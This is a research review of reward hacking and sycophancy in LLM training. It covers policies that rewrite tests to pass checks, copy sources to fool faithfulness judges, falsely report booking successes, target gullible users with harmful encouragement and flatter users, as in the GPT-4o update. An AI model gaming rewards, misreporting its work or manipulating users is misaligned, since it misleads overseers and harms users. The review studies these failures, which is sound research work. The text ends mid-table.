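The judges' flaws in these experiments were organic, but the researchers seeded the policy with the tendency to exploit them. Before seeding, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted them all, their combined exposure would be below 0.03. The three unseeded runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps, although they used the most vulnerable judge. In the main seeded runs, the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would probably include by accident.

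Huang and colleagues saw hacking without any seeding, but their policy wrote far more answers during training. At 8,192 responses per step, it had written about 3.7 million by step 450, compared with 76,800 in a complete run by Lyu and colleagues. At the same natural rate of 19 in 174,760, about 400 of those 3.7 million answers would have contained one of the patterns. This is only an illustration, because the two policies differ, but it shows how a pattern that almost never appears in a small experiment could matter in a large one.

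For the same reason, 1.92 is not a general safety threshold. With more responses per step, a pattern with the same propensity is rewarded more often, but each response usually has less weight in the update. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the order of the training problems, the number of responses and the learning rate can all affect when hacking starts, even from the same starting policy. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed.

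Larger runs also need larger audits. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 samples, its propensity could still be as high as 0.075%. Its exposure could then be as high as 0.19 with 256 responses per step, or about 6 with 8,192. EleutherAI has tried to estimate such rare behaviour with importance sampling, which makes exploits more common in the sample and then corrects for this, but its estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude.

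The evidence for exposure comes from a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, maths problems with integer answers, and a list of patterns that researchers already knew about. Nobody can calculate the exposure of a pattern that isn't on the list, and the list may not suit newer judges. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each of the listed strings on at most 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it.

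These patterns would also not mislead a person. To apply the method to a flaw that could, such as invented quotations, an experimenter would need to detect the quotations reliably and measure the judge's false-positive rate on many different ones, since some are more convincing than others.

### The starting policy's history

If propensity matters, then the policy's earlier training can determine the result of an experiment on judges. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave policies arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The policy could rewrite both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test that determined the reward. The researchers also checked the answers against the original puzzle, but did not use this check as a reward.

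When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but in about 1.2% of these o4-mini had cheated unprompted. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

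The reward had the same flaws throughout, so a small change in the policy's history determined whether it exploited them. Fine-tuning may also have influenced which flaw the policy exploited. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, which was one of the tricks o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without fine-tuning, changed the target number in the puzzle. The two models also differ in size, which may explain part of this difference.

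Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. In all three models, cheating began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%, and in two it also levelled off lower. This is stronger evidence that propensity matters than Lyu and colleagues' test of their seeding doses, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Earlier reinforcement learning can leave similar habits. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a logical rule that explained why some trains go east and others west. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had been through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, sometimes just listed the eastbound trains. This satisfied a checker that looked only at the given examples. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not had this kind of training, never did this. These models differ in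 many other ways, but Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model, one with a weak checker and one with a stricter checker. Only the copy trained with the weak checker developed the habit.

An experimenter who starts with a model like GPT-5 could blame the new judge for a habit the model already had. To avoid this, Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which date from late 2024, just before this kind of reinforcement learning became a standard part of training. By the end of their experiment, Phi-4-mini overwrote the tests in 99.9% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had already had reinforcement learning, did so in 79.0% and 75.2%. The hacking didn't depend on earlier reinforcement learning, but comparing different model families can't show how much that earlier training contributed.

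Using older models makes the cause of hacking easier to identify but is less realistic, since developers now routinely include reinforcement learning in training. An experimenter who prefers a current model can first sample it to see how often it already produces the behaviour, then compare training on the judge's reward with training on the true reward, as Wen and colleagues did. If the behaviour becomes more common only with the judge's reward, the model's earlier training can't fully explain the increase.

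## Who should measure the outcome when the training judge may be wrong?

Besides the training judge, every experiment needs an evaluator that decides whether the policy misbehaved but gives no reward. This evaluator can't detect errors it shares with the training judge, so the choice of evaluator depends on which errors the two share.

| Evaluator | Errors it may share with the training judge | What it can detect |
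|---|---|---|
| Hidden answer key | None on the answers it covers, but it ignores the argument for them | Wrong answers, but not whether they convince anyone |
| Stronger judge with the same rubric | Omissions in the rubric; weaknesses common to language models | Exploits that fool only the weaker judge |
| Panel from several model families | The same, apart from one family's peculiarities | Exploits that fool only one family |
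| Judge without the rubric | Weaknesses common to language models | Answers that meet the criteria but are worse overall |
| People with limited time | Human habits that the training judge learned or copied | Whether people accept the answers |

An experiment needs both an answer key and human subjects to show that a policy misleads people. If an LLM judge replaces the human subjects, the experiment can show only that the policy misleads that judge.

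### Answers that copy their sources

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions using supplied documents. The reward came from quick-to-compute measures of wording, used as proxies for qualities that LLM judges assess, such as whether the documents support the answer. The models learned to copy the documents word for word.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, accuracy fell from 0.51 for the untrained model to an average of 0.21 for the trained policies, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. Among 12 retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (r = −0.74). A judge without a reference answer, which gave no reward during training, would still rate the copies as highly faithful, because a document always supports its own sentences. The measures that did give reward also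 failed to penalise copying.

Guessing among three options would give an accuracy of about 0.33, so an accuracy of 0.21 suggests that many outputs contained no answer. Nagori found that accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer. When a policy stated its answer first, the copied text only added clutter, a milder harm that scoring against an answer key can't detect.

RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic judge of whether documents support an answer, gave no score to 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. An average over the scored answers therefore leaves out many more of the trained policy's outputs. Missing verdicts can also make a judge look better than it is. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared candidate judges with labels from Claude Opus 4.6. One Qwen3 model matched the labels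 perfectly when it gave a verdict, but it gave none in 99.1% of cases.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found similar copying with a reward for faithfulness. After ordinary GRPO training, 81.0% of answers contained no sentence that the policy had written itself. Adding a penalty for copying led a Qwen3.5-9B policy to refuse 64.5% of requests. Its reward rose from 87.1 before training to 92.0, while its score against the reference answers fell from 45.5 to 20.2.

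Researchers can also use an answer key to test a training judge before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues constructed explanations of known quality for 60 cases, including faithful, padded and plainly wrong ones, and calculated two kinds of error. The signed gap is the average of the judge's score minus the true reward, so a positive value means that the judge scores too high on average. The selection error is the probability that the judge scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. A judge that scores every explanation 0.2 above its true reward has a signed gap of 0.2 but a selection error of zero, and under GRPO the extra 0.2 cancels out. The selection error is therefore usually more useful for choosing a training judge.

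### Two judges during training

Without an answer key, the usual substitute is a stronger judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, two judges graded the policy's answers every 20 training steps. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token and would have been too expensive to use for the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics, and tested them on questions that weren't in the training data. Besides the reference judge's score, they tracked:

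- the proxy–gold gap, which is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge rejects

If all criteria have equal weight, the gap between the judges' scores equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the reference judge credited. A small gap could therefore hide many disagreements that cancel out. Here, almost all the disagreements were in one direction. At step 600, the training judge credited the 8-billion-parameter medical policy with 87.7% of criteria and the reference judge with 48.7%. The overclaim fraction was 41.5%, so the reference judge rejected nearly half of what the training judge had credited. The reverse happened for only 2.5% of criteria.

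In the medical run, both scores rose until about step 240. The reference score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Over the whole run, the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

The researchers tried to reduce this effect by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policies in percentages or percentage points. The last three columns are averages over steps 400–600.

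| Training | Peak reference score | Later reference score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the peak but made the later decline smaller. Nearly every result comes from a single run, so the 7-point improvement in science is more convincing than the 2-point improvement in medicine. The researchers repeated only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy trained with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 for the policy trained with the full rubric, so the apparent benefit disappeared in the second run.

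The researchers don't treat Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the truth. They argue that a constant bias would move a judge's curve up or down, but couldn't make it fall while the other judge's curve rises. This is correct, but a judge's bias may not stay constant as the policy changes. For instance, if the reference judge gives lower scores for repeated headings, its scores will fall as headings spread, regardless of what the answers contain. Some evidence of decline doesn't depend on either judge. Late in the science run with the full rubric, every answer reached the length limit.

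A rise in the reference score needs more checking than a fall, because the same trick may work on both the training judge and the reference judge. The refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b worked on both.

Both judges also graded the test answers by the same criteria. None of these criteria appeared in the training rubrics, so the test could expose tricks that worked only on those rubrics, but neither judge would penalise a fault that the test rubric didn't mention. Removing the rubric from the reference judge can reveal such faults, as it did when the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues reversed its preference. However, the judge then uses its own criteria, so an experimenter should check whether its preference depends on something measurable, such as false claims, or only on style.

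### Do different models make different mistakes?

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robots, proposes a measure of how much of a policy's improvement is real. A panel that supplied no reward during training scores the first and last checkpoints, and the experimenter divides the panel's gain by the training judge's gain. If the training judge's score rises by 30 points and the panel's by 15, the ratio is 0.5. The survey recommends reporting both gains as well, because the ratio is unstable when the training judge's gain is small.

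The ratio measures how much of the gain the panel confirms, but the panel can be wrong. If three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but if they make exactly the same mistakes, the rate is 30%, no better than with one judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

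κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

For multiple-choice questions, c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. The chance level, c_exp, assumes that each model keeps its accuracy but spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. If both models are right 60% of the time and there are ten options,

c_exp = 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)/9 ≈ 0.38.

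If the models actually agree 69% of the time, κ_p is about 0.5. A value of zero means they agree as often as expected by chance. Unlike some earlier measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because better models are also more similar to capable judges. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still significant for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

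In a separate analysis of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Judges chosen from the best available models may therefore be less independent than their different developers suggest. The models analysed are now old, and the analysis covers multiple-choice questions rather than persuasive text. Similarity before training also doesn't show whether the same exploit would fool the models. An experimenter with an answer key can check directly how often the training judge and the reference judge accept the same wrong answers from the trained policy.

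An alternative is to show the reference judge different material from the training judge. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, asked a model to link two words through a chain of common phrases and to criticise its own answer. The training judge read everything, so the model could raise its reward by defending bad links instead of criticising them. To measure the chain's quality, the researchers removed the commentary and had a judge score only the chain. The commentary then can't influence the reference judge, even if that judge has the same weaknesses as the training judge. This is harder with an essay, where the argument is part of the answer.

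### Checking the evaluator against people and hidden data

Biddulph and Carroll also checked the LLM judges that detected reward hacking. Two people each labelled 120 examples using the judges' instructions. The judges agreed with them on 88% of labels, while the two people agreed with each other on 93%. The 93% is a useful comparison because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. LLM judges aren't perfectly consistent either. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Claude Opus 4.6 matched its own reference labels only 95.5% of the time when run with the candidates' settings.

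If the cases are independent, 88% agreement on a sample of 120 is compatible with a true rate between about 82% and 94%. The uncertainty is greater for the cases that matter most. If only 30 of the 120 contain the exploit and the judge classifies 26 of them correctly, its true accuracy on exploits could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. A small check can rule out a useless judge, but it can't establish a difference of a few points between two policies.

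In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) checked their judges in several ways. They gave seven AI agents tables of synthetic data and asked them to write programs that predicted one column. The agents could see their score on a public test set, which contained a shortcut. In one task, for example, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the test set, so a program could look up their values instead of predicting them. The researchers also scored every program on a hidden test set without the shortcut. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then decided whether each submission was reward hacking.

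The two original judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. A third judge, from a family that none of the agents belonged to, agreed with them on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs. Neither original judge was significantly more lenient towards agents from its own family. This is compatible with the findings of Goel and colleagues, whose judges had to rely on their own knowledge. Prasad and colleagues gave their judges the program and its scores on the hidden set, which left less room for favouritism.

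The two judges' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ) was 0.87 overall but only 0.52 on one task, where the labels were random and no program could do better than chance on new data. The first judge classified 11.7% of the runs on this task as reward hacking, and the second classified 21.0%. These figures imply that the judges gave the same verdict on about 87% of the runs, mostly because both usually found no hacking. But the first judge flagged fewer than half of the runs that the second flagged. When misbehaviour is rare, an experimenter should therefore report agreement on the flagged cases as well as on all cases.

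The hidden scores provide a further check. In classification runs that the judges labelled as reward hacking, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on the hidden set than on the public one. In other runs, the gap was typically half a point. Prasad and colleagues call this a test of coherence because the judges had seen the hidden scores. Withholding them from the judges would have made the test independent.

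Choosing difficult cases is a good way to find a judge's weaknesses, but agreement on those cases will be lower than on a random sample, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the overall error rate. In a training experiment, both kinds of sample should include answers from late checkpoints.

### Comparing false-positive rates before and after training

Wen and colleagues calculated false-positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the rate could be misleading if, for example, training corrected most of the easily noticed mistakes and changed nothing else.

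| | Easily noticed errors (people accept 10%) | Subtle errors (people accept 60%) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 20 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| After training | 5 | 20 | 12.5 of 25 (50%) |

The false-positive rate rises from 30% to 50%, although the policy hasn't become more convincing on any question. Comparing only the 25 questions that the policy got wrong both times gives 50% before and after, which correctly shows no change.

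Questions that both policies answer wrongly tend to be the hardest ones, so a result restricted to them may not apply to other errors. If a question has only two options, both policies must choose the same wrong one, and any change in how often people accept it comes from the argument or its presentation. On open questions, the trained policy may make a different mistake that is inherently harder to notice. People are still more likely to be misled, but the experimenter can't attribute this to better rhetoric.

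Restricting the questions also makes the sample smaller. With one verdict per answer, a study needs about 95 questions in each condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true rise is from 40% to 60%, and nearly 400 if it is from 50% to 60%. These numbers assume independent verdicts, but each person judges many answers, and some people are more trusting than others. The analysis has to allow for this, and the study may need more people as well as more questions.

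### Time limits, incentives and blinding in human studies

Annotators who check an LLM judge should have the answer key, if there is one, and as much time as they need, but human subjects whose mistakes the experiment measures should have only the information and time that users would have.

The time limit should match the situation being studied and must be the same for both policies. Testing a second limit with a separate group can show whether more time helps. If people miss errors in three minutes but find them in 15, training has made the errors slower to detect. If they still miss the errors in 15 minutes, the answers mislead careful readers too. Recording how long people spend shows whether they used the extra time.

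People should be paid for correct verdicts, so that they have a reason to check. But if 70% of the answers are wrong, someone can earn 70% of the bonus by rejecting everything unread. Showing similar numbers of right and wrong answers makes this strategy no better than guessing. The experimenter can also use the right answers to see whether people have become more trusting in general, but then has to reweight the results to estimate how often people would be misled in ordinary use.

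Evaluators should not know which policy wrote an answer, and answers from both policies should appear in random order. Nobody should judge the same question twice, because the first answer could reveal the error in the second. Training often changes the length and formatting of answers, so evaluators may still recognise the policy. Asking them at the end to guess which answers came from the trained policy would show whether the blinding worked.

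Before seeing the results, the experimenter should also set a rule for excluding evaluators, and then apply it without knowing which policy each evaluator judged. Removing the most gullible people lowers the false-positive rate, and removing them from only one condition creates a difference that training didn't cause. The rule should exclude evaluators who secretly ask a chatbot for the verdict, because their answers show whether the policy misleads the chatbot. If real users would have an AI assistant to help them check, the experimenter can give every evaluator the same assistant and record how often they follow its advice.

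## When does misbehaviour count as natural?

Human evaluators can establish that a policy misleads people, but not that ordinary training would have produced this behaviour, because the experimenter may have set up the training in a way that made it almost inevitable. Researchers call misbehaviour natural when it arises from methods that developers use anyway. Wen and colleagues presented their study as the first systematic evidence of misleading behaviour that arises this way. Whether the study fits that description depends partly on what "natural" means.

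### The test that Wen and colleagues proposed

Wen and colleagues set two conditions for U-Sophistry. The rewards, fine-tuning data and prompts must all be innocuous, meaning that nobody chose them to steer the model towards bad behaviour. The trained model must also mislead human evaluators, so exploiting an automatic score is not enough. One of their examples is a program that learned to play a boat game by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. Nobody intended this behaviour, but it fails the second condition because a person watching would not mistake it for good play.

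Wen and colleagues classify three well-known studies as I-Sophistry, including *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024). *Sleeper Agents* fine-tuned a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever the prompt contained a trigger, so neither the data nor the prompts were innocuous. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* used innocuous data and prompts, but its rewards had deliberate flaws that guided the model towards known misbehaviour such as flattery. Wen and colleagues say that neither study tested whether people were misled.

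The third study is harder to classify. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined sycophancy, the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. They used ordinary prompts to test five released assistants that nobody had set out to make sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

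To find out whether people prefer sycophantic answers, Sharma and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 266 common misconceptions. They told a model to "deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements", had it write 4,096 answers for each misconception and used a reward model to select the best. Crowd workers compared these answers with helpful corrections and usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the deceptive answer higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

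Wen and colleagues judge that the study fails their criterion for prompts because of this second experiment, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it comes closest to meeting all their criteria. The first experiment used innocuous prompts but had no human evaluators. Human evaluators took part in the second, but its prompt instructed the model to deceive. The 45% figure is still a useful measure of how often a real developer's judge would accept such answers, but it doesn't show how often a policy would write them without being told to.

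Few later studies have filled this gap. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they don't evaluate how people perceive it.

### Did their own study pass?

Chandna and colleagues argue that the reading experiment belongs in the induced class because the story text was missing. In their view, the omission nudged the model towards deception, whether or not anyone meant it to, and developers would consider it a major bug.

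In reply, Wen and colleagues say they designed the flaws in the judge but not the deception. They never prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive, and never explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They argue that if any hackable reward made a study intentional, training on ordinary human preferences would count as intentional too. They also think the deception of their human evaluators counts as unintended because those evaluators differed enough from the judge. They call intention a spectrum and accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

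The reply is convincing about the behaviour, since nobody told the policy to invent quotations. It is less convincing about the reward, because Wen and colleagues don't count the misbehaviour in Denison and colleagues' study as natural, solely because its reward was flawed. Wen and colleagues could answer that their own flaws imitated the limits of human supervision, while Denison and colleagues aimed theirs at particular kinds of misbehaviour. But the policy learns only from the scores, so the same reward function would train the same policy whether its designer added the flaw on purpose or overlooked it. The designer's intention matters mainly because it helps us judge whether other developers would end up with the same flaw.

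Another objection concerns how the researchers presented the study in the paper. The abstract describes "a standard RLHF pipeline", and the introduction contrasts the study with work that relies on non-standard engineering. But in their reply, they refer to "the model organism nature of the work". One commenter on the critique objected that they had not understood the study as model organism work, and neither had the people who cited it in their papers.

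*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the human results of Wen and colleagues' study as adding credibility to its own simulations. About a year later, Carroll co-wrote the critique of that study.

The objection changes what a reader should infer from the measurements, but not the measurements themselves. A rise of 24.1 points in the false-positive rate is a rough forecast of what RLHF does if the pipeline is standard, but an example of what can happen under conditions the researchers chose if the study is a model organism.

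### Five questions instead of one

The word "natural" combines at least five questions:

- Did anyone intend the flaw? If not, other developers could introduce it by accident too.
- Did anyone intend the behaviour? If the training asked for it, finding it shows only that the training worked.
- Is the practice common? This determines how many developers the result concerns.
- Would a competent developer have fixed the flaw? If so, it may never reach a released model.
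- Did the researchers disclose it? Without disclosure, readers can't answer the other questions.

An experiment can be natural in some respects and artificial in others. CHERRL's developers added a known bonus to the judge but left the policy to find it, while Lyu and colleagues used judges with naturally occurring flaws and seeded the policy with the bad answers. A flaw can also be accidental and rare, like a bug in one team's code, or it can come from a deliberate choice that many developers make, such as using cheap ratings.

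For estimating how often misbehaviour occurs in practice, the third and fourth questions matter most. Wen and colleagues' reply mostly addresses the first two.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

By 2024, developers were increasingly interested in training directly on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams and colleagues simulated this with a language model that played the users and rated the policy's messages. They trained the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on especially good and especially bad conversations, then collected new conversations with the updated policy and repeated the process. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only examples labelled good or bad, rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt.

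They wrote 128,000 starting situations in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking succeeded | To claim success after an error the user couldn't see, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Later messages, if the user did it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
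| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting policy almost always behaved well, apart from some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. The policy did not differ from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

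Replacing up to 75% of the training data with ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behaviour in the therapy setting. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and switched to a subtler tactic, asking users whether they were sure they wanted to travel.

Williams and colleagues concede that most real users don't behave like their simulated users, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like the simulated users' feedback. This argument is reasonable for the therapy setting, where they tested it. For the advice setting, they only suggest that a policy could learn to target a minority in the same way.

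Nobody instructed the policy to manipulate users, but the simulated feedback directly rewarded manipulation. The experiment therefore shows how a policy responds to users who reward manipulation, but not how common such users are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure soon occurred in a released product, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after introducing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

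Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations missed the sycophancy and that testers had not been explicitly told to look for it. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But OpenAI had also compared the old and new versions with real users, and it went ahead because they reacted positively.

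This case comes much closer to the ordinary meaning of "natural" than the experiments do, because OpenAI was training a real product and intended neither the flaw nor the behaviour. It also complicates the argument that a competent developer would have fixed the flaw. OpenAI fixed it only after release, and the user tests that might have revealed the problem had the same weakness as the reward.

The incident is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would be, because OpenAI diagnosed the problem afterwards and the update included more than one change. A run without the thumbs-up reward but otherwise identical would show how much that reward contributed. It is also unclear whether the update meets Wen and colleagues' second condition. Some users liked the new answers, but others recognised the flattery within days, and approving of flattery isn't the same as accepting a wrong answer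 as correct.

### How a bias in preferences reaches the policy

A developer can also get a sycophantic reward from ordinary comparisons, without missing text or thumbs-up data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when this happens. It considers prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divides the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

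Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training, r the reward, and s the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the KL penalty weight. If training finds the best possible policy, the share of agreeing answers becomes

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(s·r) over the original policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

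Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0. With s = 1, a policy that initially agrees 30% of the time rises to 54%, while one that initially agrees 1% of the time rises to 2.7%. With s = 3, the second policy rises to 17%. As with the exposure measure, the outcome depends on the policy's initial behaviour as well as on the judge.

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the difference in learned reward between an agreeing answer and a correction is log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The reward therefore favours agreement on average exactly when the mean of these differences across all such pairs is positive.

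It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% each have a 1% chance. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average and weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. With s = 1, however, agreement would become more common, because strong optimisation depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers, which in this example agree with the user.

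Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on question-answering prompts with an added wrong suggestion or unjustified objection. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion or objection and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also sampled several answers from a policy and picked the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more answers, the one they picked agreed more often on these prompts and less often on the others.

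The flaw in these reward models is natural, but the test prompts and answers are artificial, so the 30–40% isn't the share of real conversations in which training would increase sycophancy. On the remaining prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score differences in each direction.

Evidence from real training is similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from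 that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three forms they measured decreased.

Sycophancy was also present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so its presence in a released model doesn't show that RLHF created it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to released ones. It distinguished how firmly a model held an answer from how far a user's claim moved it. For example, a claim that reduces the right answer's lead by 2 units of log-odds changes the model's answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3. A trained model might therefore change its answers less often only because it started out more confident.

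Yao and colleagues found that deferring to claims in the prompt and giving in to objections have different origins. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable person's. Base models largely kept their answers when the user merely objected, but every version with further training gave up its answer more often than its base model did. That training included imitation of good answers and direct training on preference pairs, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of a reward model.

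### Why users and paid annotators are different cases

Chandna and colleagues doubt that Wen and colleagues' study shows how often optimising for feedback from paid annotators causes harm. They don't dispute that optimising for user feedback has caused harm in real products.

One reason to separate the two is that a policy often has information about the user who will rate it. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the ratings given by 2% of users by one point and lowers everyone else's by one point. If the policy encourages everyone, its average rating falls by 0.96. If it can identify the 2% and encourage only them, its average rises by 0.02. A policy that can't distinguish between users gains from the encouragement only if more than half of them give higher ratings in response.

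The prompt usually contains no information about the annotator who will read the finished conversation. Williams and colleagues point out that the policy can then learn only tricks that work on annotators on average, so they expect annotator feedback to be harder to exploit than user feedback. Tricks of this kind exploit weaknesses that people share, such as the tendency to accept a plausible quotation, which Wen and colleagues studied.

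The rater's beliefs may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a reward will be more sycophantic if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. A user who believes a myth may prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent annotator may know better or have no opinion. An experimenter could test this by having people rate answers to their own questions and to other people's, then training a reward model on each set of ratings.

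Payment alone doesn't determine which case applies. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, paid workers rated answers in conversations they held themselves. Williams and colleagues consider this closer to user feedback. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also rate answers to their own prompts. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' study may therefore have learned some preferences typical of users. But their policy answered questions about stories and received no information about individual raters, so it could not have learned to target particular people.

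### The cases compared

The table applies the five questions to the cases discussed here.

| Case | Flaw intended? | Behaviour intended? | Practice common? | Would a competent developer fix it? | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading task with the missing story | Yes, according to the researchers | No | Chat votes as a reward, yes; a judge without the source, probably not | Yes, once they noticed | Only partly |
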